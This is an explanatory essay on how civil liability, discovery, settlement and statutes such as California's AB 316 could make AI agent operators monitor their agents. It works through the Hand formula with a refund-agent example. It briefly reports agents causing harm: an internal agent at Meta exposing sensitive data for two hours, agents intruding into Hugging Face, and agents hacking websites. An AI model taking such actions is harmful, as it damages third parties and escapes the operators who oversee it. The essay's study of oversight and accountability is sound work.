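# How civil liability and legal discovery could shape monitoring duties for AI agent operators

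## AI agents, their operators and the path of a civil lawsuit

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as browsers, code or payment systems, with little human input per step. Few laws require a business that runs such agents to monitor them, record what they do or detect their failures. Private lawsuits may fill part of that gap. Someone harmed by an agent can sue the business, and a court will then judge whether the business took reasonable care. The court can also order the business to hand over its records. A business that expects this has a reason to monitor its agents even where no statute requires it. The strength of that reason depends a good deal on how civil cases run in practice, and in the United States very few of them reach trial.

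### What agents do and who answers for them

A chatbot's text usually causes harm only when a person acts on it, but an agent can act without waiting for a person. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents, uses hacking as an example. A chatbot may write malicious code that someone then runs, while an agent can carry out the break-in on a website itself. To be included in the index, a product had to work with minimal oversight and pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own (a tool call is one use of an outside program or service). It also had to be able to change things on a computer as well as read them, and to handle vague instructions.

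People keep more control over some agents than over others. Several chat assistants stop after each set of actions and wait for the next prompt. Two of the five browser agents in the index gave users no easy way to step in once a task had begun. Six business platforms let agents start from a trigger, such as an incoming email, and finish with nobody involved. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) report in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that between November 2024 and February 2026, "action" tools, which edit files, run code or move money, rose from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

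Up to four parties matter when an AI agent causes harm. The developer builds the model or the agent product. The operator, called the "deployer" in some statutes, is the organization that puts the agent to work. A developer that runs its own agents is also an operator. The user gives the agent its instructions. The injured third party may have had no dealings with any of them. For example, if a haulage firm buys an invoicing agent from a software company, the software company is the developer, the haulage firm is the operator, and the clerk who types the request is the user. If the agent posts an outsider's bank details online, that outsider is the injured third party.

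The developer and the operator of an AI agent each control only part of the result. Staufer and colleagues give the example of HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, and its customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Developer and operator can agree by contract on who pays for a failure, but that contract does not bind an injured consumer, according to lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis underlies PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars defendants who built, altered or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm on its own.

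The user's permission may not help the operator either. In March 2026 a federal court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity's shopping agent, which signed in to Amazon accounts at their owners' request but without Amazon's permission. The case concerns computer-access law and is on appeal, so it doesn't settle anything about negligence, but it shows how easily an agent's work can affect people and companies that never agreed to it.

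### Logs, traces and monitoring

A log is a time-stamped record that a system makes automatically as it runs. A trace is the linked set of log entries for one agent task: instructions, outputs, tool calls, approvals and results. With a trace, an investigator can follow a payment back to the instruction that triggered it, whereas scattered logs may record only that the payment left an account at 14:02. Monitoring means that people or software examine an agent's behaviour during or soon after its work, so that someone can intervene.

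An operator that logs its agents' actions but doesn't review the logs may hold a complete record of a failure it has never noticed. That is awkward in court, because the record proves both what happened and that the operator could have known.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a Partnership on AI paper by Madhulika Srikumar and twelve co-authors, describes the most demanding form of monitoring. In real-time failure detection, automated systems track an agent as it works, flag anomalies, and then either halt the agent or call in a person. Under the paper's approach, only some agents would require this, because the need grows with the stakes of an agent's actions, how hard they are to undo, and what the agent's design lets it do, such as choose its own tools or remember past sessions. An agent that transfers money or deletes records needs far more of this monitoring than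 one that books meetings.

The interval between the start of a failure and the moment the operator notices it is the detection time. In March 2026 an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to Srikumar and Nguyen. (The intrusion by agents into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, is another example of harm by agents.)

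Shortening that interval costs money in several ways. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents sign up new clients. Logging every model call and reasoning step produces more data than the bank can practically store and process, and other companies hold some of the data. Software that checks the agents' work adds computing costs. Anthropic's real-time classifiers, which look for policy violations in a model's output, at first added 23% to the cost of running the model. The company cut this to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a more expensive analysis only on what the light check flagged. People also have to review the alerts, and deciding whether an agent's refusal of a client was defensible or discriminatory takes knowledge of banking. An operator that argues in court that monitoring is too expensive will have to specify which cost it means, because at least one,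 the computing cost of classifiers, has fallen very fast.

AI agents vary in how much monitoring they support. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, ten provided detailed traces of the agent's actions and six showed only summaries of its reasoning. Twelve offered no monitoring of usage, or nothing beyond a notice when the user hit a limit. These counts rest on public documents, so some products may do better than the counts suggest. But *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, a separate report by Partnership on AI, similarly found that the software frameworks on which companies build agents do not consistently generate the records needed to monitor them. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring, is still developing a shared format, and its *AI Agent Observability* sets out the plan. When Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed the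 field for the US standards agency NIST in *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems*, practitioners repeatedly asked them for guidance on monitoring. So an operator may lack a trace because its product never made one, rather than because the operator deleted it.

### The four elements of negligence

Many suits over agents are likely to rest on negligence, which is liability for harm that results from failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The plaintiff, the party who sues, has to establish four things:

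- Duty: the defendant owed the plaintiff an obligation to take care.
- Breach: the defendant's conduct fell below the standard of care, the level of precaution against which a court measures it.
- Causation: the breach brought about the harm, and the harm was of a kind that someone in the defendant's place could have foreseen.
- Damage: the plaintiff suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

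*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) sets out the same four in British law but questions whether they fit, because an agent may take hundreds of decisions after a single prompt and the person who typed it can hardly foresee them all. Rick Wagner, a Colorado trial lawyer, is much less troubled in Colorado Lawyer's *AI-Assisted Decision-Making and Emerging Tort Liability* (2026). He argues that once an organisation selects a system, sets its parameters and builds it into daily work, the system's outputs are part of the organisation's own conduct. Colorado courts do not ask whether the defendant could foresee exactly how the injury came about.

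The two positions are closer than they look, because the doubt is about individual users and Wagner is writing about institutions, which operators resemble. But Wagner's precedents involve insurers' claims software that applied fixed rules, and a court might find an agent's behaviour harder to foresee. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* also acknowledges that the difficulty will shrink as how agents fail becomes common knowledge.

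### From complaint to judgment

A federal civil case begins when the plaintiff files a complaint and delivers a copy to the defendant. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases* explains that the complaint describes the injury and how the defendant caused it, and asks for money or an order to stop the conduct. The plaintiff has normally seen none of the operator's logs by then. The operator may already have a duty to preserve them, because that duty begins once a lawsuit is reasonably expected, which can be well before anyone files.

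The defendant's usual first move is a motion to dismiss, which argues that the complaint would fail even if everything in it were true. For fifty years such motions were hard to win because, under a 1957 precedent, a court could dismiss a complaint only if no set of facts could support it. The Supreme Court dropped that test in *Bell Atlantic Corporation v. Twombly* (2007) and now requires enough facts to make the claim plausible. *The Supreme Court — Leading Cases* (2009) traces how the Court confirmed two years later, in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*, that the new test also applies outside antitrust, the field in which *Twombly* arose. The test can be a real obstacle for someone harmed by an agent. They must give a plausible account of the operator's carelessness without the records that would show it, using only what is visible from outside, such as the emails the agent sent, press reports and the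 operator's public statements.

If a complaint survives a motion to dismiss, the case usually moves to discovery, where each side can compel the other to produce relevant documents, data and testimony. Records matter most at this stage because traces show what the agent did, and alerts show what the operator knew and when. Lawyers can also question an engineer under oath about who read the alerts.

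If the plaintiff sues on behalf of a group, the judge must decide whether to certify the class, which depends on whether the members' claims have enough in common to be resolved in one case. Judges deny certification about as often as they grant it. *Class Action Litigation Report 2026* (Masarek and Hopkins, 2026) used data from Lex Machina, a litigation analytics service, to count rulings in federal class actions from 2023 to 2025. Excluding classes certified only for settlement, it found 449 denials, 413 grants and 95 partial grants. The most frequent ground for denial was that common questions did not outweigh individual ones, or that a class action was not the better way to handle the dispute. An operator's logs can help the plaintiffs if they show the same error across thousands of accounts, or help the operator if they show that the errors were largely unrelated.

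Either party can then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without trial, which the judge may grant when the evidence leaves no real dispute about the facts that matter. A full trace can end the case at this stage in favor of either party, while a gap in the trace can leave a question for the jury. At trial, the plaintiff must show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible.

This process is slow. In the class actions that Masarek and Hopkins studied, the median time from filing was 759 days to certification and 1,434 days to trial, among cases that reached those stages. A log that a system deletes by default after 90 days would be gone well before either stage unless someone had intervened to preserve it.

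### Why cases that settle still change conduct

Federal courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to September 30, 2025, and 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Table C-4*. The share was 4.3% in 1990, according to U.S. Courts' *Table 4.10*. The 2025 total includes 162,125 cases from one category of personal-injury suits between citizens of different states. These cases hardly ever go to trial, but excluding them raises the 2025 share to only about 0.6%.

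The other 99.6% includes cases that judges dismissed or plaintiffs dropped, as well as settlements. In *What is the Settlement Rate and Why Should We Care?*, Eisenberg and Lanvers (2009) examined about 3,300 federal cases from two districts and estimated a settlement rate of 66.9% for 2001–2002. The rate was highest for tort cases (suits over civil wrongs such as negligence) in eastern Pennsylvania, at 87.2%. The study found no reasonable way of counting that supported the familiar claim that over 90% of all filed cases settle. Masarek and Hopkins classify 63% of recent class actions as likely settlements, and only 109 cases reached trial in three years. It is therefore fair to say that most cases settle, though the share is smaller than people tend to assume.

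What a business expects to pay in a settlement can still affect how careful it is. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, works this out in a simple model. A potential injurer spends an amount *x* on care, which leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of an accident, and pays *z* if the accident happens. The injurer chooses the *x* that makes total expected cost as small as possible:

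*x* + *p*(*x*)*z*

For an injurer who takes any care, this means spending until one more dollar of care saves exactly one dollar of expected payments. A larger *z* therefore never lowers care and, above a threshold, raises it. The injurer chooses the same level of care whether *z* is a verdict or a settlement.

Settlement does, however, change who sues. In Shavell's example, a victim must spend $45,000 to prepare a case and another $60,000 to try it, for an award of $100,000. If trial were the only way to collect, the victim would lose money by suing and so would not sue, and the injurer would take no care. If the two can settle, the victim can spend the first $45,000 and then credibly threaten to go to trial, which would bring in $40,000 after the remaining expense. Trial would cost the injurer $165,000, including $65,000 in trial costs, so any settlement between $40,000 and $165,000 leaves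 both better off than a trial. A settlement of $90,000 would make the suit worth bringing, and the prospect of paying it would give the injurer a reason to take care.

The effect reverses when the victim would have sued anyway, because a settlement then costs the injurer less than the trial it replaces. In another of Shavell's examples, an injurer who takes no care has a 50% chance of causing an accident. The prospect of a $90,000 settlement lowers the chance to 2.4%. Putting the $140,000 cost of a trial into the same formula gives 1.9%.

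Shavell assumes that the victim always wins at trial and leaves out what the injurer spends before trial. Both simplifications matter for agents. An operator's discovery bill is a pretrial expense, and it can be large enough to force a settlement by itself. Justice David Souter wrote in *Twombly* that the threat of this expense would "push cost-conscious defendants to settle even anemic cases", and CCBJ's *Supreme Court's Twombly Decision Should Benefit Defendants In Many Commercial Cases* welcomes the passage. Careful and careless operators both pay this bill, so it mainly rewards having fewer accidents. The settlement amount is more sensitive to the quality of the monitoring because it depends on what each side thinks the records would prove.

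### How a practice becomes a de facto requirement

A de facto requirement is a practice that no rule mandates but that is too costly to skip because of how courts treat its absence. An operator remains free to run its agents without monitoring them, but it faces the consequences if someone sues. Monitoring could become a de facto requirement in three ways, which can operate together.

If judges and juries come to regard monitoring as part of the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable operator does, an operator that doesn't monitor its agents is in breach. Lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit expect this kind of change and warn that what passes for reasonable care today may look like negligence once industry standards become established.

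When records are missing, a court may in some circumstances draw an adverse inference, meaning it concludes that the evidence would have hurt the party that lost it. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes going further for AI agents by treating missing or self-serving logs as evidence of defective design, which could also shift the burden of proof onto whoever controlled the logging. Existing law on lost evidence starts from a duty to keep what was lost, so it does not treat an operator that never made a log as having lost evidence.

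The remaining route is the cost of collective suits. An error that takes $50 from one customer is not worth a lawsuit, but the same error across 100,000 accounts is a $5 million claim before legal fees. Until the operator notices the error, the agent may keep repeating it on more accounts.

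## How negligence law can require an operator to monitor

A plaintiff who blames an operator for not monitoring its agent must prove the four elements of negligence: duty, breach, causation and damage. The most useful American precedents on breach are two boat cases, one about a barge with nobody aboard and the other about two tugs with no working radio. In both, the missing precaution was a way of noticing danger in time.

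### Duty, and the losses negligence may not cover

Duty is usually the easiest element of negligence to establish. Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and that most defendants don't contest it. An operator whose agent sends payments or schedules surgery creates a risk through its own activity, so it would struggle to argue that it owed no one a duty of care.

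In most states, the judge also asks at this stage whether the harm was foreseeable, though courts in Arizona and Wisconsin have dropped foreseeability from the duty question. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) gives the example of a hospital agent that wrongly moves a cardiac patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. In New York, where judges look closely at the facts of each case, the agent's developer could argue that nobody could have anticipated this particular error, and might win before the case reached a jury. Abungu wants judges to ask more generally whether a person was injured because an agent malfunctioned, was misused or acted against its makers' intentions. If so, the developer would owe a duty, and the jury would consider the details later.

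He argues that developers chose accurate but opaque designs and shouldn't be able to use the resulting unpredictability as a defense. This argument applies only partly to operators, who chose the agent's tools and permissions but not the model's architecture.

A bigger obstacle may be that many agent failures cost people only money, while Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury. Choi notes that courts often dismiss negligence claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss without injury to a person or property, and leave such disputes to contract law. A minority of courts allow these claims if there is a clear limit on who can sue, and data-breach cases are a notable exception. So a customer who loses money to a faulty agent may have to sue for breach of contract, even if the operator was plainly careless.

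### The Hand formula

The best-known test for whether a precaution was required comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. In January 1944 a tug's crew adjusted the mooring lines of some barges at a Manhattan pier, and six barges soon broke loose. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller broke a hole near the barge's bottom. Two tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept her afloat, but her bargee, the man who looked after her, had gone ashore 21 hours before the barges broke loose. Nobody was aboard to notice the leak, and she sank with her cargo of flour.

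Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the bargee's absence counted against the barge's owner. He went through a century of decisions and found no general rule. The reason, he wrote, is that an owner's duty depends on the probability *P* that the barge will break away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. The owner is liable for leaving out a precaution if

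*B* < *P* × *L*

Hand used the formula, without numbers, to explain why the duty to keep someone aboard varies with place and time. A storm or a crowded harbor increases the danger, but "the barge must not be the bargee's prison". The court held only that the owner should have had a bargee aboard during daylight working hours, unless the bargee had an excuse for being absent. It did not decide whether anyone had to be there at night. By the same reasoning, an agent might need close monitoring while it issues payments and very little while it drafts text for a person to check.

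### A refund agent as a worked example

Suppose a retailer runs an agent that handles refunds. Each year there is a 20% chance that the agent develops a fault that costs other people $30,000 a day. Without monitoring, the retailer finds the fault after 20 days and $600,000 in losses. With perfect monitoring, it finds the fault after one day and $30,000 in losses. Given the 20% chance of a fault, perfect monitoring cuts the expected yearly loss from $120,000 to $6,000, a reduction of $114,000.

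Real monitors miss things. One that catches 70% of faults saves 70% of that amount, or $79,800. The expected loss that remains is

0.2 × $30,000 × (0.7 × 1 day + 0.3 × 20 days) = $40,200

If the monitor costs $60,000 a year, it saves more than it costs, so a reasonable retailer would have it. Suppose the plaintiff argues that the retailer should also have spent $400,000 a year on people to review every refund. Even if the reviewers never made a mistake, they could save no more than the remaining $40,200, so the retailer is not negligent for leaving them out.

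| Precautions | Yearly cost | Expected loss to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Monitor that catches 70% of faults | $60,000 | $40,200 | $100,200 |
| Monitor plus flawless human review | $460,000 | $0 | $460,000 |

The cost of a precaution should be compared with the loss it would prevent, which is usually less than the whole loss. A $100,000 monitor isn't justified if it would prevent only $79,800 of a $120,000 loss, even though it costs less than the full $120,000.

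Speed also matters, because each day of detection time in this example adds $6,000 to the expected yearly loss. If the 70% monitor took six days to raise the alarm instead of one, it would save only $58,800 and would no longer be worth its price.

The retailer could also limit the damage, for example by capping the agent's refunds so that a fault costs others at most $10,000 a day. The expected loss without monitoring would then be $40,000, and the 70% monitor would save only $26,600. Under the Hand formula, the retailer would have no duty to buy the $60,000 monitor, although a cap has a drawback if it delays legitimate refunds. Giving the agent more work has the opposite effect. If the daily loss without the cap were ten times as large, $402,000 of expected loss would remain after monitoring, and a flawless $400,000 review would be barely worthwhile. But reviewing ten times as many refunds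 would probably cost far more than $400,000.

The 20% would be the least certain number in a real case, because few operators know how often their agents will fail. Partly for this reason, Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes a central database of AI failures and near misses. The parties may not need an exact figure, though. With the other numbers fixed, the $60,000 monitor is required whenever the yearly chance of a fault is above about 15%, so their experts would only have to argue about whether the chance is higher than that. Jurors, who normally decide breach, don't have to do this calculation. They weigh how likely the injury was, how serious it could be and what precautions were available.

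### Why common practice is not a complete defense

An operator may reply that hardly anyone in its industry monitors agents. The tug owners in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) had a similar argument. Two tugs were towing coal barges at sea when two of the barges sank in a storm. No law required the tugs to carry radios, and neither had a reliable one to receive the forecasts. According to Quimbee's summary of the case for law students, four other tugs in the area did have radios, heard the warnings and sheltered in Delaware.

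Witnesses at the trial said radio use was almost universal. Hand, who wrote this opinion too, disagreed, because only one company equipped its tugs with radios and the other sets belonged to the crews. He still held the tug owners at fault, because a suitable radio was cheap, reasonably reliable and a great protection to the barges. In a passage Whitney reproduces for an economics course, Hand writes that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

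Automated checks on agents increasingly resemble the radio in *The T.J. Hooper*. Many agent products offer little or no monitoring of usage, so an operator could fairly say unmonitored agents are common. But classifiers like Anthropic's can now add very little to the cost of running a model, and under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could find that operators should have adopted such cheap checks before most of them did. Full traces with expert reviewers are harder to compare to a radio because they are still expensive, and because a bank needs more help to understand why an agent refused a client than a captain needs to understand a storm warning.

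Courts judge doctors and lawyers by the customs of their profession, because experts in those fields often disagree about what is best. Choi thinks this more deferential standard may suit AI while its methods are changing so fast. Someone who followed a recognised minority practice would then have taken enough care. Even under the ordinary standard of reasonable care, Choi does not expect developers to use cutting-edge research that few have put into practice. He is writing about developers, however, and a retailer that buys an agent off the shelf has a much weaker claim to be judged by professional custom.

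### What the operator knew or should have known

Breach also depends on what the operator could have foreseen. Abungu explains that courts look at what the defendant knew or should have known at the time, and do not require it to have foreseen the exact injury. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two equally drunk friends drive home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they were equally negligent because they exposed other people to the same risks. According to Abungu, *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) takes the same view of AI, requiring only that a reasonable developer or user could have foreseen the general category of harm. For the retailer, that category would be wrong refunds, and it would not matter that nobody predicted the strange reasoning that led to them.

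"Should have known" refers to constructive knowledge, which means the court treats a defendant as knowing what a reasonable person in its position would have found out. An operator therefore can't avoid liability just by not monitoring its system. If 300 customers complain about missing refunds in the first week, the retailer will have trouble claiming that it first heard of the fault on day 20. *AI Tort Liability* (MacKenzie, 2025), written by a retired judge, lists several ways an operator can be negligent, including letting a system run without adequate human oversight and relying on it for high-stakes decisions despite known accuracy problems.

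If monitoring was not worth its cost, a reasonable operator would not have done it, so a court has no reason to find that the operator had constructive knowledge of what a monitor would have revealed. Other warning signs, such as the customers' complaints, would still count as evidence of what the operator should have known.

An alert that nobody acts on is much worse for the operator. Before the alert, the retailer faced a 20% chance of a fault at some point in the year, but now it has specific evidence that something may be wrong today. Even if only one alert in ten is real, ignoring one carries an expected loss of $57,000 (a tenth of the $570,000 that the fault would cost over the next 19 days), while checking it might take an employee an hour. *Carroll Towing* cites two earlier cases that show how a warning matters. In *The Sadie*, the Second Circuit upheld a finding of negligence against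 the owner of a barge left without a bargee despite storm warnings. In *The Trenton*, it excused a bargee who was away for the night when a storm arose, because no danger had been apparent when he left.

The people who judge an operator's monitoring already know that something went wrong. Htin worries that courts will infer from the accident itself that someone was careless, especially when even the developer can't explain the failure. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns companies that jurors may see an agent's unexpected behavior as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards. An operator's best protection against this hindsight is probably a dated record of the risks it considered and the monitoring it chose in response.

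### Would monitoring have stopped the harm in time?

A plaintiff must prove that the operator should have monitored its agent and that the injury would not have happened but for its failure to do so. The court in *Carroll Towing* divided the damage on this basis. A bargee on board could not have kept the barges from breaking loose, because the tug's crew would have ignored his protests, so his absence did not reduce what the barge's owner could recover for the collision. But he would have seen the leak and called for help, so the court made the owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

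Detection time also limits which of the refund agent's losses can be blamed on a lack of monitoring. The fault costs $600,000 over 20 days, but a monitor that needs a day to find it would not have prevented the first $30,000. A customer who lost money on the tenth day may be able to blame the lack of monitoring, but one who lost money on the first day can't. For some failures, a day is too long. The agent at Meta exposed data for two hours, so a daily review would have found the problem only after it was over. If an agent deletes the only copy of a file, a later alert won't bring it back, so the plaintiff would have to argue for a different precaution, such as requiring approval before any deletion.

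The standard of proof can defeat a claim even when the operator should have monitored. Suppose the best available monitor costs $20,000 and catches only 40% of faults. It would save $45,600 a year, so a careful retailer would buy it. But the plaintiff has to prove that monitoring would more likely than not have prevented the loss, and a 40% success rate is not enough by itself. The plaintiff would need evidence about the particular fault, for example that it belonged to a type the monitor almost always caught. Detailed traces could provide that evidence.

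Someone must also have been ready to act on the warning. In *The T.J. Hooper*, the plaintiffs presented evidence that the tugs' captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecast. An agent operator's staffing records could matter for the same reason, because they can show whether anyone was on duty to respond to an alert sent at 2 a.m.

Some courts shift the burden of proof to the defendant when the defendant's conduct has left the plaintiff without evidence. Abungu cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. The California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would have been a witness. Failing to monitor an agent likewise removes both a safeguard and a source of evidence. But the motel had broken a statute that required either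 a lifeguard or a warning sign, and few agent operators are subject to a comparable rule.

Finally, the harm must not be too remote. This requirement, called proximate cause, limits liability to injuries of the same general kind as the foreseeable risk. Defendants sometimes argue that someone else's independent act broke the chain of causation between their carelessness and the injury. Choi finds this argument much less persuasive when the act was the AI system's own, because whoever released a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible for it. The argument is stronger if a third party has retrained the model and its behavior has changed substantially. Its strength is somewhere in between when an attacker hijacks the agent, since courts have sometimes found hijacking foreseeable.

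### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's AB 316 puts part of this reasoning into a statute. Under Civil Code § 1714.46, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

The ban was largely preventive. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) acknowledges that there were no examples of a defendant winning with this argument. The committee's one example of an attempt came from Canada, where a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline claimed that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a tribunal rejected the claim and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

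The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about the AI, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) records that the Senate amended the bill on September 2, 2025, to clarify which defenses and evidence it leaves available. Under the final text, a defendant may still present any other affirmative defense, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or company was partly at fault.

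This leaves courts with a fine distinction to draw. The retailer can't argue that the agent acted by itself, but it can argue that no reasonable retailer could have foreseen what the agent would do, and it may rely on the same facts for both arguments. The permitted argument is about the retailer's own knowledge and precautions, so making it exposes the retailer to questions about what it was monitoring. AB 316 doesn't require monitoring or lighten the plaintiff's burden of proof. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, acknowledged this and called the bill a small step.

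### Can human overseers keep up?

Htin's main objection to human oversight is that people are bad at it. In a 2016 experiment, a robot guided participants through a simulated fire emergency. It had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. People also lose concentration when they watch a system that nearly always works. Before the crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in 2021, the pilots did not check their engine instruments for several minutes after the autothrottle malfunctioned. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car collision had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

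Sometimes a person can't check the AI's output. If a hospital uses AI because it can find tumors that doctors cannot see, a doctor can't confirm its findings by looking at the same image. Htin writes that the burden of checking, *B*, then approaches infinity, which could mean that nobody is ever negligent for failing to check.

That conclusion goes too far, because checking every output is only one precaution. The hospital could also follow up positive findings with a biopsy, regularly test the system on cases with known answers, or limit what the system may decide. Similarly, in the refund example, reviewing every refund was far too expensive, but the retailer still had to buy the automated monitor, and a cap on refunds might have worked even better.

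The evidence about inattention weakens one common defense. An operator may point out that an employee was supervising the agent, but if that employee had to approve thousands of nearly always correct actions a day, a plaintiff can argue that the supervision was never likely to work. Htin would hold operators negligent for putting a person in this position without designing the job around human limits. For instance, the system might make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the AI's answer. Employers would also train staff on how the system fails, and both operators and developers would have to keep monitoring it after release. These are proposals rather than existing law, but the Hand formula already supports much of the argument, since a reviewer who catches 10% of faults prevents far less harm than one who catches 70%.

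### When reasonable care leaves a large risk

In the refund example, the retailer buys the monitor and takes all the care that negligence law demands, but other people still lose an average of $40,200 a year. That is about a third of the original expected loss, and the retailer pays none of it. Hawthorne raises this problem for agents in general in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, suggesting that negligence may not be an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk to third parties.

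The main alternative is strict liability, under which the operator pays for the harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. *Just Strict Liability* makes a moral case for it, arguing that people owe one another a kind of attention that machines cannot give. On this view, someone who delegates a task to a machine has failed the people it affects, even if doing so was reasonable, and owes compensation because of the delegation itself.

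In economic terms, strict liability would not necessarily lead to more monitoring. A retailer that had to pay for all the harm would choose the monitor without human review, because its total in the table, $100,200, is the lowest. It would make the same choice under negligence, but its customers would then bear $40,200 of that total. Having to pay this amount itself could affect whether the retailer used the agent at all. If the agent earned $80,000 a year before these costs, it would be worth running under negligence, where the retailer would pay $60,000 for the monitor, but not under strict liability, where it would pay the full $100,200.

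Strict liability would also give the retailer a reason to look for better precautions that no court has thought of. Choi accepts this advantage only where the defendant knows more than others about how to prevent harm. Operators may not meet this condition, because they often know less about an agent's weaknesses than its developer does. If the defendant doesn't know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost, strict liability works only as a penalty, although Choi thinks it remains the right choice for people who believe AI is not ready for public release. Htin adds that strict liability could stifle open-source development, and prefers negligence because it can impose a continuing duty to monitor a system that changes after release. Ramakrishnan also defends negligence, with qualifications, as a way to govern the large general-purpose models that most agents run on.

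The case for strict liability seems strongest when an agent injures strangers who gain nothing from it and could not have protected themselves. But Choi observes that courts have retreated from strict liability in general, and that even product liability, which was meant to be strict, now depends largely on whether the manufacturer acted reasonably. If that continues, an operator's liability will still depend heavily on its monitoring.

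### Vicarious liability and the UK statement

An employer is normally liable for its employees' negligence at work, however carefully it supervised them. Extending this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI agents would make an operator liable for an agent's mistakes without proof that it should have monitored the agent better. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* argues for such an extension. *Acting with AI* compares cases where an agent drifts away from what anybody intended to an employee's "frolic" or "detour", the terms courts use to decide whether a worker strayed too far from the job for the employer to be liable.

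The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, rejects vicarious liability for the wrongs of an AI system in England and Wales. The panel published its final statement on liability for AI harms on July 7, 2026, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), but the statement does not bind the courts. The panel reasons that a party can be vicariously liable only for the wrongs of another legal person, which an AI system is not, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

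A claimant in England would therefore usually have to identify a careless human decision. According to Slaughter and May, the UKJT suggests looking for it in the system's design, testing and deployment rather than in its output. An operator could be liable for harm that its AI caused while acting autonomously, unless the harm was unforeseeable. California's position is similar, since AB 316 stops defendants from using the AI's autonomy as a defence but still lets them argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The UKJT is also willing to relax the proof of causation. Where several parties' carelessness contributed to a single harm, it sees no reason in principle why a claimant could not succeed by showing that one party "materially contributed" to the damage. That could help someone whose loss came partly from a developer's faulty agent and partly from an operator's failure to monitor it.

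English law also imposes some duties on businesses that they cannot pass on, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work and a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. If an AI system causes harm that one of these duties was meant to prevent, the UKJT considers the business likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in using the system. A hospital in Abungu's surgery example might therefore be liable even if it had monitored the scheduling agent well. A retailer with a faulty refund agent could still defend itself by showing that it had taken reasonable care.

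## How statutes, technical standards and insurance terms define reasonable care

"Reasonable care" has no fixed definition, so someone who sues an operator over poor monitoring has to show the court what adequate monitoring would have been. Statutes matter most, because violating one can be enough to prove that the operator breached its duty. Agency rules, technical standards and common practice usually count only as evidence, which a jury may reject. Insurance terms rarely come up in court, but they can change what an operator does long before anyone sues.

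### When breaking a statute is negligence in itself

Under negligence per se, a defendant that breaks a safety statute without an excuse has breached its duty of care, and the jury does not weigh the costs and benefits of the precaution. In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), a man was driving a buggy at night without the lights state law required when he died in a collision with a car. The trial judge let the jurors decide how much the missing lights mattered, but New York's highest court held that driving without them was negligence in itself, although their absence still had to have contributed to the collision.

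Other states are more lenient. California presumes that the defendant was negligent, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done. Massachusetts treats the violation only as evidence of negligence. Even New York treats violations of agency regulations and city ordinances only as evidence.

The legislature must also have meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. In the English case *Gorris v Scott* (1874), waves washed sheep off a ship that lacked the pens the law required. Their owner lost because the pens were meant to stop disease from spreading among the animals. Similarly, if lawmakers required operators to keep logs so that regulators could inspect them, an operator could argue that the law was never meant to protect customers from wrong refunds. A missing log also rarely causes a loss in the way that a failure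 to monitor can.

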